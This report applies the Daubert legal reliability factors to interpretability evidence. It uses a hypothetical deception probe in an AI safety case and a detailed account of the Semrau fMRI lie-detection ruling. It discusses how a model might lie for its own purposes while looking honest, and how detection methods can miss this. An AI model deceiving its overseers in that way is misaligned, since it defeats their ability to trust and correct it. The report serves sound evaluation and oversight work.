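# Judging AI interpretability evidence by the Daubert reliability factors

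## The Daubert test and the kinds of interpretability evidence

Federal judges in the United States use the Daubert test to decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The test is named after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court gave trial judges five things to consider about a scientific technique, which lawyers call the Daubert factors: whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known error rate is, what standards control its operation, and whether scientists generally accept it.

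Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and produces new text from the result. Anyone with full access to the model can record those numbers, and researchers have built tools that search them for signs of what the model is doing, including signs that it is lying. Interpretability evidence is a claim about an AI system based on measuring or altering this internal activity, not only on the system's outputs.

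A regulator, an outside evaluator or a developer's own release committee may have to decide how much weight to give a claim based on interpretability evidence. This report calls any of them a reviewer. Reviewers usually know less about the method than the people presenting it, and they have to decide before the science has settled. Trial judges have long been in the same position, and the Supreme Court wrote the Daubert factors for them.

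### From Frye to Daubert

The older American rule came out of a dispute over a lie detector. In 1922 James Alphonso Frye stood trial for murder in Washington, and his lawyers called William Moulton Marston, a psychologist with a law degree who believed he could detect lies by measuring blood pressure. The theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes conscious effort, which raises systolic blood pressure in a pattern an examiner can tell apart from ordinary nerves. The trial judge refused to hear the result or to let the test be run in front of the jury, which convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

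The appeals court upheld the conviction in 1923. *On Evidence* (Lepore, 2015) reprints the 669-word opinion in full. The judges wrote that a technique crosses from the experimental to the demonstrable somewhere in a "twilight zone", and that they would admit only what had "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Marston's test had not gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. The judges did not name Marston, describe his experiments or mention how often the test was wrong, and the general acceptance rule did not require them to.

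Under *Frye*, a judge could essentially count how many experts in the relevant field accepted a method, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the reference manual on science for federal judges. This was both the rule's appeal and its weakness. The rule spread through federal and state courts. In 1975 the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect. Rule 702, on expert witnesses, required only that a qualified witness's specialised knowledge "assist" the judge or jury in deciding the facts, and did not mention general acceptance. For the next eighteen years, lawyers disagreed about whether *Frye* still applied.

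The case that settled the matter concerned Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Two families sued its maker, claiming the drug had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of existing epidemiological data. The district court held that scientists did not generally accept these methods of establishing causation, excluded the experts' testimony, and ruled for the company without a trial.

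The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the sole test. It found no support for it in Rule 702 and thought so rigid a requirement was at odds with the "liberal thrust" of the Rules. But the majority read the phrase "scientific knowledge" in Rule 702 as a limit on expert testimony. The expert's claim must come from the scientific method, and the trial judge, as gatekeeper, must find it more likely than not that it does before the jury hears it. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would oblige judges to become "amateur scientists". The same worry applies when a release committee of lawyers and product managers has to judge a report on activations.

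The Court offered five factors to help judges with this task. Testing matters because science advances by trying to prove hypotheses false. Peer review and publication make it more likely that someone will notice a flaw, though sound new work may not have reached a journal yet. A judge should also consider the known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards and controls and whether people follow them. General acceptance still counts as one factor among several.

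The list is deliberately flexible: no factor is decisive, some will not apply to a given technique, and judges may add their own. The committee that drafts the Rules chose not to write the five factors into Rule 702 when it amended the rule in 2000. Its notes, which accompany the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), collect further questions that courts had found useful. These include whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations and, from the later case of *General Electric v. Joiner*, whether the analytical gap between the data and the opinion is too wide.

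The Supreme Court left the lower courts to apply the test. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, excluded the Bendectin experts again. They had done their research for the lawsuit, had not published it, and had not explained their methods. The judges wrote that this left "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". The families therefore lost the case, even though they had won the argument about *Frye*. The Ninth Circuit did not bar research done for litigation, but it asked for some other objective support, such as a published method that at least a recognised minority of scientists follow. That allowance would matter to an AI developer, since much of the evidence about a new model exists only because the developer wants to release it.

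### Rule 702 and the demand for fit

The present Rule 702 places the burden on the proponent, the party that offers the evidence, and since an amendment in 2023 it does so in express words. The proponent must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge "will help the trier of fact", meaning the judge or jury who decides the facts;
- the testimony is "based on sufficient facts or data";
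- it is "the product of reliable principles and methods";
- the opinion "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the case at hand.

Since *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the judge's duty has covered engineers, appraisers and every other kind of expert as well as scientists.

Reliability is a lower standard than correctness, according to an appeals court quoted in the committee's notes in the U.S. Code. A judge may admit two experts who contradict each other if both used sound methods. Interpretability evidence that satisfied every Daubert factor would therefore deserve consideration, but the reviewer could still find its conclusion false.

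*Daubert* also requires that evidence "fit" the question in dispute, which is a matter of relevance and separate from whether the science is sound. This requirement is easy to overlook when the science is impressive. In the Court's example, astronomy can establish whether the moon was full on a certain night, which helps if the issue at trial is how dark it was. But if the issue is whether a defendant was more likely than usual to behave irrationally, the same evidence does not help unless somebody first shows that full moons affect behaviour. Fit belongs to the first of the four requirements, since evidence that answers a different question does not help decide the one in dispute.

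### Probes, sparse autoencoders, features and interventions

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses probes, attribution methods and concept-based approaches alongside mechanistic analysis, which tries to work out the steps of a model's computation. It warns that these methods differ in how strong a claim they can support. Most of them start from the activation, which is the vector of numbers, often several thousand long, that a model computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or piece of a word).

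A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and predicts a property, such as whether the statement the model is producing is deceptive. The commonest sort is linear:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05. To train the probe, researchers collect statements already labelled deceptive (y = 1) or honest (y = 0), run them through the model, and record h at a chosen layer. They then adjust w and b, but not the model, to minimize the average of −[y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score)], which is large when scores are close to the wrong label. The researchers then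 pick a threshold, and the probe flags any statement that scores above it.

A successful probe shows only that some direction in the activations separates the two sets of training statements. That direction might track deception, or it might track anything else that differs between the sets, such as the presence of an instruction to lie. A good score also does not show that the model uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, lists information, exploitability, behaviour and role as separate conditions to check before concluding that a model relies on a representation.

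A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. In the basic design, an encoder computes f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) from the activation h, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once, and the researcher sets λ to balance the two. The dictionary usually has many more entries than h has numbers, because models appear to pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions, so a single number in h seldom has a clear meaning. The reconstruction is never perfect, and anyone who looks only at the dictionary will miss what the reconstruction leaves out.

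A feature is a direction in activation space said to represent a concept. Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a candidate, but researchers also obtain features in other ways, such as by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't name its entries, so a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which an entry is most active and writes a label. The label is a hypothesis. A feature labeled "deception" could turn out to respond to any text about lying, including a crime novel or a paper on lie detectors. A developer who reports that the deception feature was inactive is therefore claiming both that the direction was inactive and that the label is right.

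In an intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If h is the activation and d is a direction of length one, they can remove d by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, or strengthen it by replacing h with h + αd for some chosen α. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is better evidence about the feature than any list of passages that activate it, because it shows that the feature affects behaviour. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), an essay on when a model's reports about itself could count as evidence, calls for this kind of experiment, in which researchers identify a state independently of the reports and intervene on it while keeping the prompt fixed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) goes further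 and reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that trace a causal chain through real entities in the model and yield testable predictions. A probe score alone would not qualify, because it is only a correlation. However, a large enough α pushes the activations to values that the model never reaches on its own, and its behaviour there may reveal little about its normal operation.

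### Scoring a probe

Measuring how good a probe is requires ground truth, meaning right answers known independently of the probe. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The counts below are invented results for a probe tested on 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers not used in its training.

| | Ground truth: lie | Ground truth: honest |
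|---|---|---|
| Probe flags it | 800 | 1 |
| Probe does not flag it | 200 | 999 |
| Result | Sensitivity 80% | Specificity 99.9% |

A lower threshold would catch some of the 200 missed lies but cause more false alarms. Calculating either figure requires knowing whether the model lied, which is easy to establish when researchers told it to lie and much harder when they did not.

### A deception probe in a safety case

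Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of the argument concerns deception. The developer's researchers ask the model several thousand factual questions, sometimes telling it to answer truthfully and sometimes telling it to lie. They train a linear probe on the activations and obtain the scores in the table. They then run the probe on 500 transcripts from pre-release tests in which the model wrote code, handled email and dealt with simulated customers, and nobody told it to lie. The probe flags none of them. The developer cites this result in the safety case as evidence that the model does not deceive.

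The developer is the proponent here, and its evidence has some merit. A model that deceives skilfully will look honest in its outputs, so a probe of its internal activity could catch what a behavioural test misses. If that activity is alike whenever the model lies, whatever the reason, then 500 transcripts in which the probe detected no lie are some evidence of honesty. But the inference depends on this assumption, and the researchers validated the probe on lies the model was told to tell, while the reviewer wants to know about lies it might tell for purposes of its own. This is the moon problem again, where a sound answer to one question is offered as the answer to another. The developer must also infer the model's conduct after release, which the probe has not observed, from these transcripts.

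Daubert applies to a case like this only by analogy, because Rule 702 binds federal judges but not regulators or release committees. A judge screens evidence for a jury to weigh, but a reviewer will often do both. A trial also has an opposing party with every reason to attack a weak expert, while a release committee may hear only from the team that built the probe. Reviewers of safety cases have to assess predictions, whereas courts mostly determine what happened.

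Still, such evidence also matters to reviewers outside court. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that understanding model internals could help companies assess the risks of their most capable models and meet their evaluation duties under the European Union's AI Act, but concedes that it is uncertain how technical progress will carry over into governance. The Act also calls for technical documentation of how high-risk systems reach their decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether this documentation could come from circuit discovery, a method for finding the part of a network that performs a task. Mahale ran the same tool on the same model under thousands of defensible settings and turned each finding into a statement for the file. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of settings. The study covered only one model, GPT-2 small, and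 one task. Even so, an official who read one such statement could not tell from it that another competent analyst might have filed a different one.

General searches in December 2026 found no court decision on the admissibility of a probe score, a feature or an intervention, though they could easily have missed an unreported trial court order. If a lawsuit depended on what a model was doing internally, an expert would probably present the readings, and Rule 702 would apply directly rather than by analogy.

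Federal rule-makers have been working on the related problem of AI output that a party offers as proof of something else, such as a facial recognition match. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that Rule 702 already covers AI that a testifying expert relies on. A proposed Rule 707 would have extended the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert. After mixed public comments, the committee revised the proposal in May 2026 and kept it for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving closer to shelving the project. Professor Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), argues that the existing rules are mostly sufficient because experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable. He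 argues that the gap is in the rules for witnesses who are not experts.

The draft note to Rule 707 is still useful to reviewers. Under it, judges would ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand, whether evaluators independent of the developer had tested it, and whether the other side had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge would usually exclude the output unless validation studies show a low error rate. The same questions could apply to a deception probe, since nobody can tell how it reached its result just by reading its several thousand weights.

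The closest comparison among decided cases is lie detection in people. Litigants have offered functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity, as proof that a witness was telling the truth. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Off-Label Neuroimaging* that all of these attempts have failed, including the leading example, *United States v. Semrau*.

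## United States v. Semrau: why a court excluded fMRI lie detection

Lorne Semrau, a clinical psychologist, owned two companies that sent psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. The psychiatrists circled a billing code for each visit, and Semrau's staff claimed the money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. According to the appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), Medicare cut its Mississippi payment for the code the psychiatrists usually circled from $37 to $23 in July 2003. Twenty days later, one of the companies began billing these visits under a different code, which paid $45. It billed nearly all of them at the higher rate for the next year and a half, and stopped four days after a grand jury subpoena arrived.

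Federal prosecutors charged Semrau with sixty counts of health care fraud and twelve of money laundering, alleging about $3 million in fraudulent billing. They also alleged that he had charged separately for the AIMS test, a test of involuntary movements that should have been part of a routine visit. To convict him of fraud, they had to prove intent. Semrau said that the billing codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from an insurer's telephone helpline. His lawyer told the court that the case would "boil down almost totally" to whether Semrau was telling the truth about what he had been thinking (Jones and Shen 2011, *Brain Scans as Evidence*).

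In late 2009, the lawyer contacted Steven Laken, the founder of Cephos, a Massachusetts company that sold fMRI lie detection. Laken agreed to test Semrau and testify at Cephos's expense. He later acknowledged that the company could profit if courts began to admit such evidence.

### How the Cephos test worked

An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen levels, which change with activity in different parts of the brain. In the studies behind the Cephos method, a volunteer "stole" either a ring or a watch, then denied in the scanner having taken either. One denial was a lie and the other was true, so the researchers could compare the two in the same brain. Volunteers usually earned a bonus, such as $50, if the lie went undetected. From these and other studies, Laken and his colleagues settled on three regions, all on the right side towards the front of the brain, that tended to be more active during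 lies. Other research groups had found that other regions predicted lies better.

For Semrau's test, Laken and the defence lawyer wrote a set of questions about the charges, such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" A screen displayed each question with an instruction to answer with the truth or with a lie. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* explains the comparison. Suppose Semrau was innocent. Under "Truth" he would answer no, honestly, and under "Lie" he would answer yes, falsely, so the three regions should be more active under "Lie". A guilty man sticking to his story would give the same two answers, but now the "no" would be the lie and the "yes" an admission, and the regions should be more active under "Truth". In outline, then, the test computed

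D = activity under "Truth" − activity under "Lie"

and Laken called the subject deceptive if D was positive and not deceptive if it was negative. Twenty neutral questions, such as "Do you like to swim?", supplied a baseline, and twenty more about matters such as gossip and taxes only filled time.

The design is clever because the same statement can be truthful or a lie depending on what the speaker believes. But it works only if a lie told on instruction produces the same pattern of brain activity as a lie told to avoid prison. The developer's deception probe depends on a similar assumption.

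### The three scans

Semrau arrived at the scanner at six in the morning on 30 December 2009. He practised on a computer until Laken was satisfied that he understood the task, then had two scans of about sixteen minutes each. The first concerned the billing codes, and afterwards he mentioned some fatigue but did not ask for a longer break. The second concerned the AIMS tests, and this time he complained that he was very tired and had struggled to read the long questions.

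Laken analysed the data five days later and classified Semrau as "not deceptive" on the billing codes but "being deceptive" on the AIMS tests.

Laken then proposed another scan on the AIMS tests only, with shorter questions and later in the day. The result of that scan, done at about 7 p.m. on 12 January 2010, was "not deceptive". Laken considered this the more valid of the two AIMS results because Semrau had not been tired. He concluded from the brain scans that Semrau was telling the truth on both subjects.

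The prosecution asked the court to keep Laken from testifying. Tu Pham, a magistrate judge (a judge who handles preliminary matters for the trial judge), held a two-day hearing in May 2010. Laken appeared for the defence, and the prosecution called Marcus Raichle, a neuroscientist, and Peter Imrey, a statistician. Pham's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010), issued in the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, advised excluding the testimony, and the trial judge adopted it. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, upheld the exclusion in September 2012.

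The two rulings carry different kinds of authority. Pham had to decide whether the evidence was reliable. The Sixth Circuit asked only whether the trial court had abused its discretion, and it could not consider research published since the hearing. Its opinion therefore establishes only that a judge could reasonably exclude the scans on the 2010 record, not that fMRI lie detection is ineffective.

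### Testing and peer review

Pham accepted that Laken was a qualified expert. He considered the first two Daubert factors together and found both largely met, because the theory could be tested, researchers had tested it in the laboratory, and journals had published the results.

Pham was more critical in his footnotes. The first peer-reviewed study of fMRI lie detection had appeared only in 2001. Between then and 2008, researchers reported thirteen studies, with between five and thirty-one subjects each. Only three tried to distinguish truth from lies within one person. The others averaged results over a group, which can show that a region was more active during lies but not whether this was true of all the subjects or just a few. Pham noted that more studies had come out since.

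On appeal the government did not contest these findings, though it pointed out that most of the supporting research came from Laken. Stranch raised a doubt about testability that Pham had not. Measuring a lie detector's accuracy requires knowing whether the person actually lied. Only Semrau knew that, so nobody else could say with certainty which of the three scans was right. The same would be true of most cases where a lawyer might want to use the method.

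*More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a forensic science blog, criticizes the Sixth Circuit for treating these factors superficially. Being testable is no evidence that a theory is true, since the prediction that the moon will turn into green cheese in 2075 is also testable. Publication means little until someone has read what the papers found and how other scientists responded. This seems right, and Semrau illustrates it, since the published papers turned out to be the prosecution's best material.

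### The error rate

According to Pham, Laken and his colleagues had reported accuracy of 86% to 93%. The appeals court wrote that Laken quoted a range of 86% to 97% at the hearing and conceded under cross-examination an "unexpected" fall to 71% in a 2009 study of a mock act of sabotage. Imrey testified that the proposed error rates rested on "almost no data" and did not apply to Semrau's circumstances.

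Pham found that the method had no known error rate for people outside the laboratory, though he did not settle what the rate was inside it. Laken's own publications supported this finding. The sabotage study, which Laken co-wrote, had warned that its volunteers faced nothing like the jeopardy of a real suspect. It also said that nobody knew whether the method worked on people outside the age range of 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63. Laken told the court he had assumed that age made no difference because he had seen no effect of age within the range he studied, but he agreed that the method's performance on a 63-year-old was "unknown".

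The defence argued on appeal that Pham had invented the distinction between the laboratory and the real world. Stranch answered that courts had made it before, for handwriting analysis and the polygraph, and that the fMRI researchers made it themselves. Pham accepted that realistic error rates might be hard to obtain, and wrote that a court might one day admit the method without them if the research, the standards and scientific opinion all improved.

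### What "6 percent" meant

Laken also had to explain why the second scan, which flagged Semrau as deceptive, should count for less than the third, which cleared him. He cited fatigue and a figure from his report, which stated that a finding of deception in someone claiming to tell the truth was "accurate only 6% of the time". Most readers would take this to mean that a person the scan flags has a 6% chance of lying. Imrey told the court that such a claim was "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect".

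The 6% figure was the test's specificity. As Laken explained at the hearing, the test correctly identified only about 6% of truth-tellers, so it would classify roughly nineteen in twenty honest people as liars. He called this "a huge false positive problem".

How much a flag is worth depends on how often the test flags liars compared with honest people. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

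likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

On the most favourable assumption, that the test catches every liar, the ratio is 1.00 / 0.94, or about 1.06. Multiplying the odds that someone is lying by this ratio gives the odds after the flag. A juror who initially put the chance that Semrau was lying at 50% would raise it to about 52%. The flag was therefore very weak evidence that he was lying, but it did not lower the chance to 6%. With these figures, a flagged person has a 6% chance of being a liar only if about 6% of the people tested were lying. Yarkoni (2010), in *fMRI, not coming to a courtroom near you so soon after all*, interpreted the 6% as the chance that a flagged person is lying, and doubted it partly because lying is probably fairly common among people accused of serious fraud.

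Laken was therefore entitled to say that the second scan was poor evidence against Semrau. But the same 6% specificity weakens the two scans in Semrau's favour. A result that clears someone has a likelihood ratio of (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, and it is evidence of honesty only if this ratio is below 1. At that specificity, the test would have to detect more than 94% of liars. If it detected 90%, it would clear 10% of liars and only 6% of honest people, so being cleared would be evidence of lying.

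Laken's report described a result like the third scan's as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". He drew on the sabotage study, whose results were more modest. In *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (Kozel, Johnson and colleagues, 2009), one group of volunteers damaged and stole compact discs holding incriminating video footage, and another group did not. Both groups then denied the sabotage in the scanner. The same volunteers took the ring-and-watch test, which correctly identified the lie in 25 of 36 people. The researchers reported the sabotage results only for people on whom this simpler test had worked and for whom they could reach a verdict. Among these, the scans correctly identified all nine saboteurs (100% sensitivity) but only five of the fifteen innocent people (33% specificity).

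| | Specificity 6%, as Laken testified | Specificity 33%, as Kozel and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged, out of 100 | 94 | 67 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag, if the test catches every liar | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| Chance of lying after a flag, starting from 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Sensitivity needed before a clear result favours honesty | above 94% | above 67% |

Nine saboteurs are too few to establish either sensitivity in the last row with much confidence. A test that catches only 72% of liars would still catch all nine about one time in twenty. The figures also leave out the eleven people on whom the ring-and-watch test had failed. The rulings list the checks Laken made before scanning Semrau, such as a drug screen and a handedness questionnaire, but do not mention a ring-and-watch test.

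It is not clear where the 6% came from. Laken also testified that the method mistook truth-tellers for liars 60% to 70% of the time, which agrees with the study's ten in fifteen, and Stranch gives both figures without reconciling them. *More on Semrau* similarly complains that the opinion does not make clear what each error rate refers to. Pham's footnote may explain the 6%, since it describes Semrau's score on the second scan as having "placed him at '6% Specificity'". Perhaps Laken compared that score with those of the study's innocent volunteers and found that about one in fifteen looked less deceptive than Semrau. If so, the 6% describes Semrau's score rather than the test's error rate.

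The source of the 71% is also unclear. The sabotage results were 14 correct out of 24, or 58%, and the ring-and-watch results were 69%. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a brief from a research network on law and neuroscience, gives a range of 71% to 90% for mock-theft experiments, so the 71% probably belongs to the ring and watch. None of this would have made the evidence admissible. But two federal courts and several experts discussed an error rate at length, and a reader still cannot tell from the record what it was.

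### Standards and general acceptance

Laken described the protocol he followed in his own examinations. Pham found that the field had no agreed standards for testing real suspects, and that Laken appeared to have broken his own protocol by scanning Semrau again. Researchers in the studies Laken cited had never retested a subject after finding deception. Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have indicated deception again.

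The retest had some justification. Laken knew of a study in which accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points as people tired, and Semrau had complained of fatigue on the day of the original scans, before anyone had seen the results. However, Laken admitted that fatigue could also have spoiled the first scan, which had come out in Semrau's favour and was not repeated.

Stranch called the procedure a "best two out of three" and was more troubled by the argument from false positives. If most honest people fail the test, an examiner can always justify another scan and keep scanning until the person passes. A liar with a 10% chance of passing each scan would have a 19% chance of passing at least one of two, if the scans are independent, and the chance grows with each further scan.

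*More on Semrau* objects that the Sixth Circuit conflated whether a laboratory has a clear written procedure (standards) with whether its experiments resemble a criminal investigation (realism). A laboratory could follow a strict protocol for a test that fails outside the laboratory. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the retest, which departed from the procedure in a way unrelated to realism.

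The defence argued that the Sixth Circuit did not require unanimity or even consensus for general acceptance. Pham quoted several sceptical scholars, but the most damaging quotation came from three researchers who had worked with Laken and submitted affidavits supporting the evidence. Two of them were scientific advisers to Cephos. In 2008 the three had written in a journal that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". Pham relied on the article and gave the affidavits little weight, partly because the government had been unable to question the researchers.

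### The separate ruling under Rule 403

Pham excluded the scans on a second, independent ground, Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge keep out relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. The Sixth Circuit also agreed with this ruling, which would have been enough to keep Laken from testifying even if the method had satisfied every Daubert factor.

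The court excluded the evidence partly because the defence had arranged the test without telling the prosecution, so the government could not propose questions, approve their wording or watch. Semrau risked nothing by taking part, and Laken testified that nobody would have released unfavourable results. Earlier Sixth Circuit decisions had rejected privately arranged polygraph tests on the same grounds. Secrecy weakens a result as evidence when an outsider cannot tell how many tests there were or who chose the questions, but it does not by itself change how much one clear result from one test proves. In Semrau's case the court did learn of the unfavourable scan, because Laken's report included it alongside the retest.

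The judges also worried about the jury. American courts leave it to jurors to decide whether a witness is truthful, and Semrau wanted the scans only to make his own testimony more believable on the point that would decide the case. Stranch added, under Rule 702 itself, that jurors without scientific training would struggle to resolve the dispute over whether a retest or a defendant's age mattered, and that the testimony was more likely to confuse than to help them.

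On cross-examination, the prosecutor read Laken individual questions from the first scan and asked whether Semrau had answered them truthfully. Laken said he did not know. The method compared whole blocks of answers, so he could say only that Semrau had been truthful "overall", and he could not say how many lies a person might tell and still pass. He recalled a man who was found deceptive after lying on one question out of twenty, but he offered this as an anecdote. The scans also measured what Semrau believed in the winter of 2009 to 2010, while the charges concerned what he had intended six to eight years earlier. Laken knew of no research on lies maintained for that long.

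Pham did not formally rule on fit, because he had already found the method unreliable, but the same difficulty is also a problem of fit. The jurors had to reach a separate verdict on each of dozens of counts, and a single opinion about the whole set could not help them decide any one of them.

The jury, which never heard about the scans, convicted Semrau on three counts of health care fraud and acquitted him on all the others except two that were no longer in the case. He was sentenced to eighteen months in prison and ordered to repay $245,435. All three convictions concerned the billing codes, although the first scan had indicated that he was truthful about them. The second scan had indicated deception about the AIMS charges, but the jury acquitted him on all of those. These verdicts do not show that the scanner was wrong, since an acquittal means only that the jurors had a reasonable doubt.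 An overall finding of "not deceptive" could prove little because, as Stranch observed, it was fully consistent with guilt on a small part of the charges.

Legal scholars mostly approved of the outcome. Jones and Shen called Pham's report thorough and correct, and Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) judged the appeal rightly decided on what was then known. Both had ties to the government's side, as Jones and Shen knew both government witnesses as colleagues and members of the Stanford centre had supplied information to the prosecutor. *More on Semrau* criticised the reasoning but also found the result difficult to dispute. The Sixth Circuit thought lie detection might some day improve enough for a judge to admit it.

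Most of the defects that counted against Laken's testimony have a counterpart in the developer's deception probe, which flagged none of 500 transcripts.

| Defect in Semrau | Question for the deception probe |
|---|---|
| Only Semrau knew whether he had lied. | How could anyone establish, without the probe, that a transcript contains a lie? |
| No error rate existed for real suspects. | How often is the probe wrong about lies that nobody told the model to tell? |
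| Laken's report presented a specificity as if it were the chance that a flagged person was lying. | Given the probe's sensitivity and specificity, how likely is it that an unflagged transcript is honest? |
| The studies covered ages 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63. | Did the researchers test the probe on code, email and customer service, or only on factual questions? |
| Laken scanned again after an unfavourable result. | How many layers, thresholds and training sets did the researchers try, and when did they settle on one? |
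| Most of the supporting research came from Laken. | Has anyone outside the developer reproduced the probe's results? |
| Cephos's own advisers had written that the method was not ready. | Do researchers who build probes consider them ready for use in a safety case? |
| The prosecution learned of the test only afterwards. | Would the reviewer have heard about it if the probe had flagged twenty transcripts? |
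| The verdict covered a block of answers and no single one. | Is the developer's claim about each statement, about the 500 transcripts together, or about the model in general? |

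## Testability: what would show an interpretability claim to be false

The first Daubert factor is whether the theory or technique can be tested. The fMRI method in *Semrau* passed, although only Semrau could have checked the results of his own scans. Most interpretability methods would pass too, because researchers can run a model on the same prompt as often as they like, change any number inside it, and build an untrained copy with the same architecture, none of which they can do with a brain. But a developer can use a testable method and still not have tested the claim in its safety case. The reviewer has to ask what result would have counted against that claim, and whether anyone looked for it.

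### Four claims behind one probe score

The developer's deception probe separated lies from honest answers in the laboratory. A reader of the safety case could take that result to support any of four claims.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Presence: the activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers. | On new statements, the probe does no better than guessing. |
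| Use: the model relies on this information when it answers. | Removing the information leaves the answers unchanged, and no back-up route explains why. |
| Effect: changing the direction changes behaviour as predicted. | Strengthening or removing the direction does not change how often the model lies, or a random change of the same size does as much. |
| Label: the direction stands for deception. | It responds just as strongly to honest statements that resemble lies in some other way, such as their wording. |

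The effect claim is testable only if the researchers commit to a prediction before they alter the model. If they decide what the direction means after reading the model's output, no output could prove them wrong.

A probe score alone supports only the claim that information is present in a model's activations, because the rest of the model may not use it. Suppose the later layers receive the activation h only through a matrix W, and d is a direction for which Wd = 0. Then W(h + αd) = Wh for every α, so no change along d can affect the output. A probe whose weights point along d could still classify every statement correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, cites work from 2021 in which probes recovered properties that a real model had inherited from its input but did not use.

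### Random labels and untrained networks

Even a claim that information is present in a model needs more support than a high probe score. A linear probe with several thousand weights can fit almost any labelling of a thousand training statements, including labels assigned by coin toss. Testing the probe on new statements exposes the crudest cases of memorising, but a probe that has memorised can still score well if the new statements share words or topics with the training statements.

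In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called the control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained a probe to predict it. Because the categories are random, a probe can do well only by memorising each word's category. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 95% on the real task and 93% on the control, those scores would mostly show that it can memorise. The developer could run a similar check by giving each factual question a random label and using the same questions for training and testing.

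A second baseline replaces the model. This has a well-known precedent in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time compared many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of comparisons, and it found some that predicted the emotional content. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand comparisons on pure noise will produce about fifty apparent findings.

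*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* looks for the same kind of artefact in language models. Its main experiment used BERT, an older model from Google, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, trained the probes again, and repeated this with 100 random networks. To compare the results they computed

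p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and a result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four of them match the trained model. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks did widen in the later layers.

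This result undermines the inference that BERT had learned to represent sentiment at those layers, but not the claim that information about sentiment was present there. The random networks contained that information too, because a random network scrambles words without erasing them, and a probe can still learn which scrambled pattern goes with "excellent". In a similar test on parts of speech, the middle layers did outperform the random networks. In a third test, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last few layers. So the model does compute some geography,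 but a comparison with guessing would have counted everything the embeddings supplied as part of that computation.

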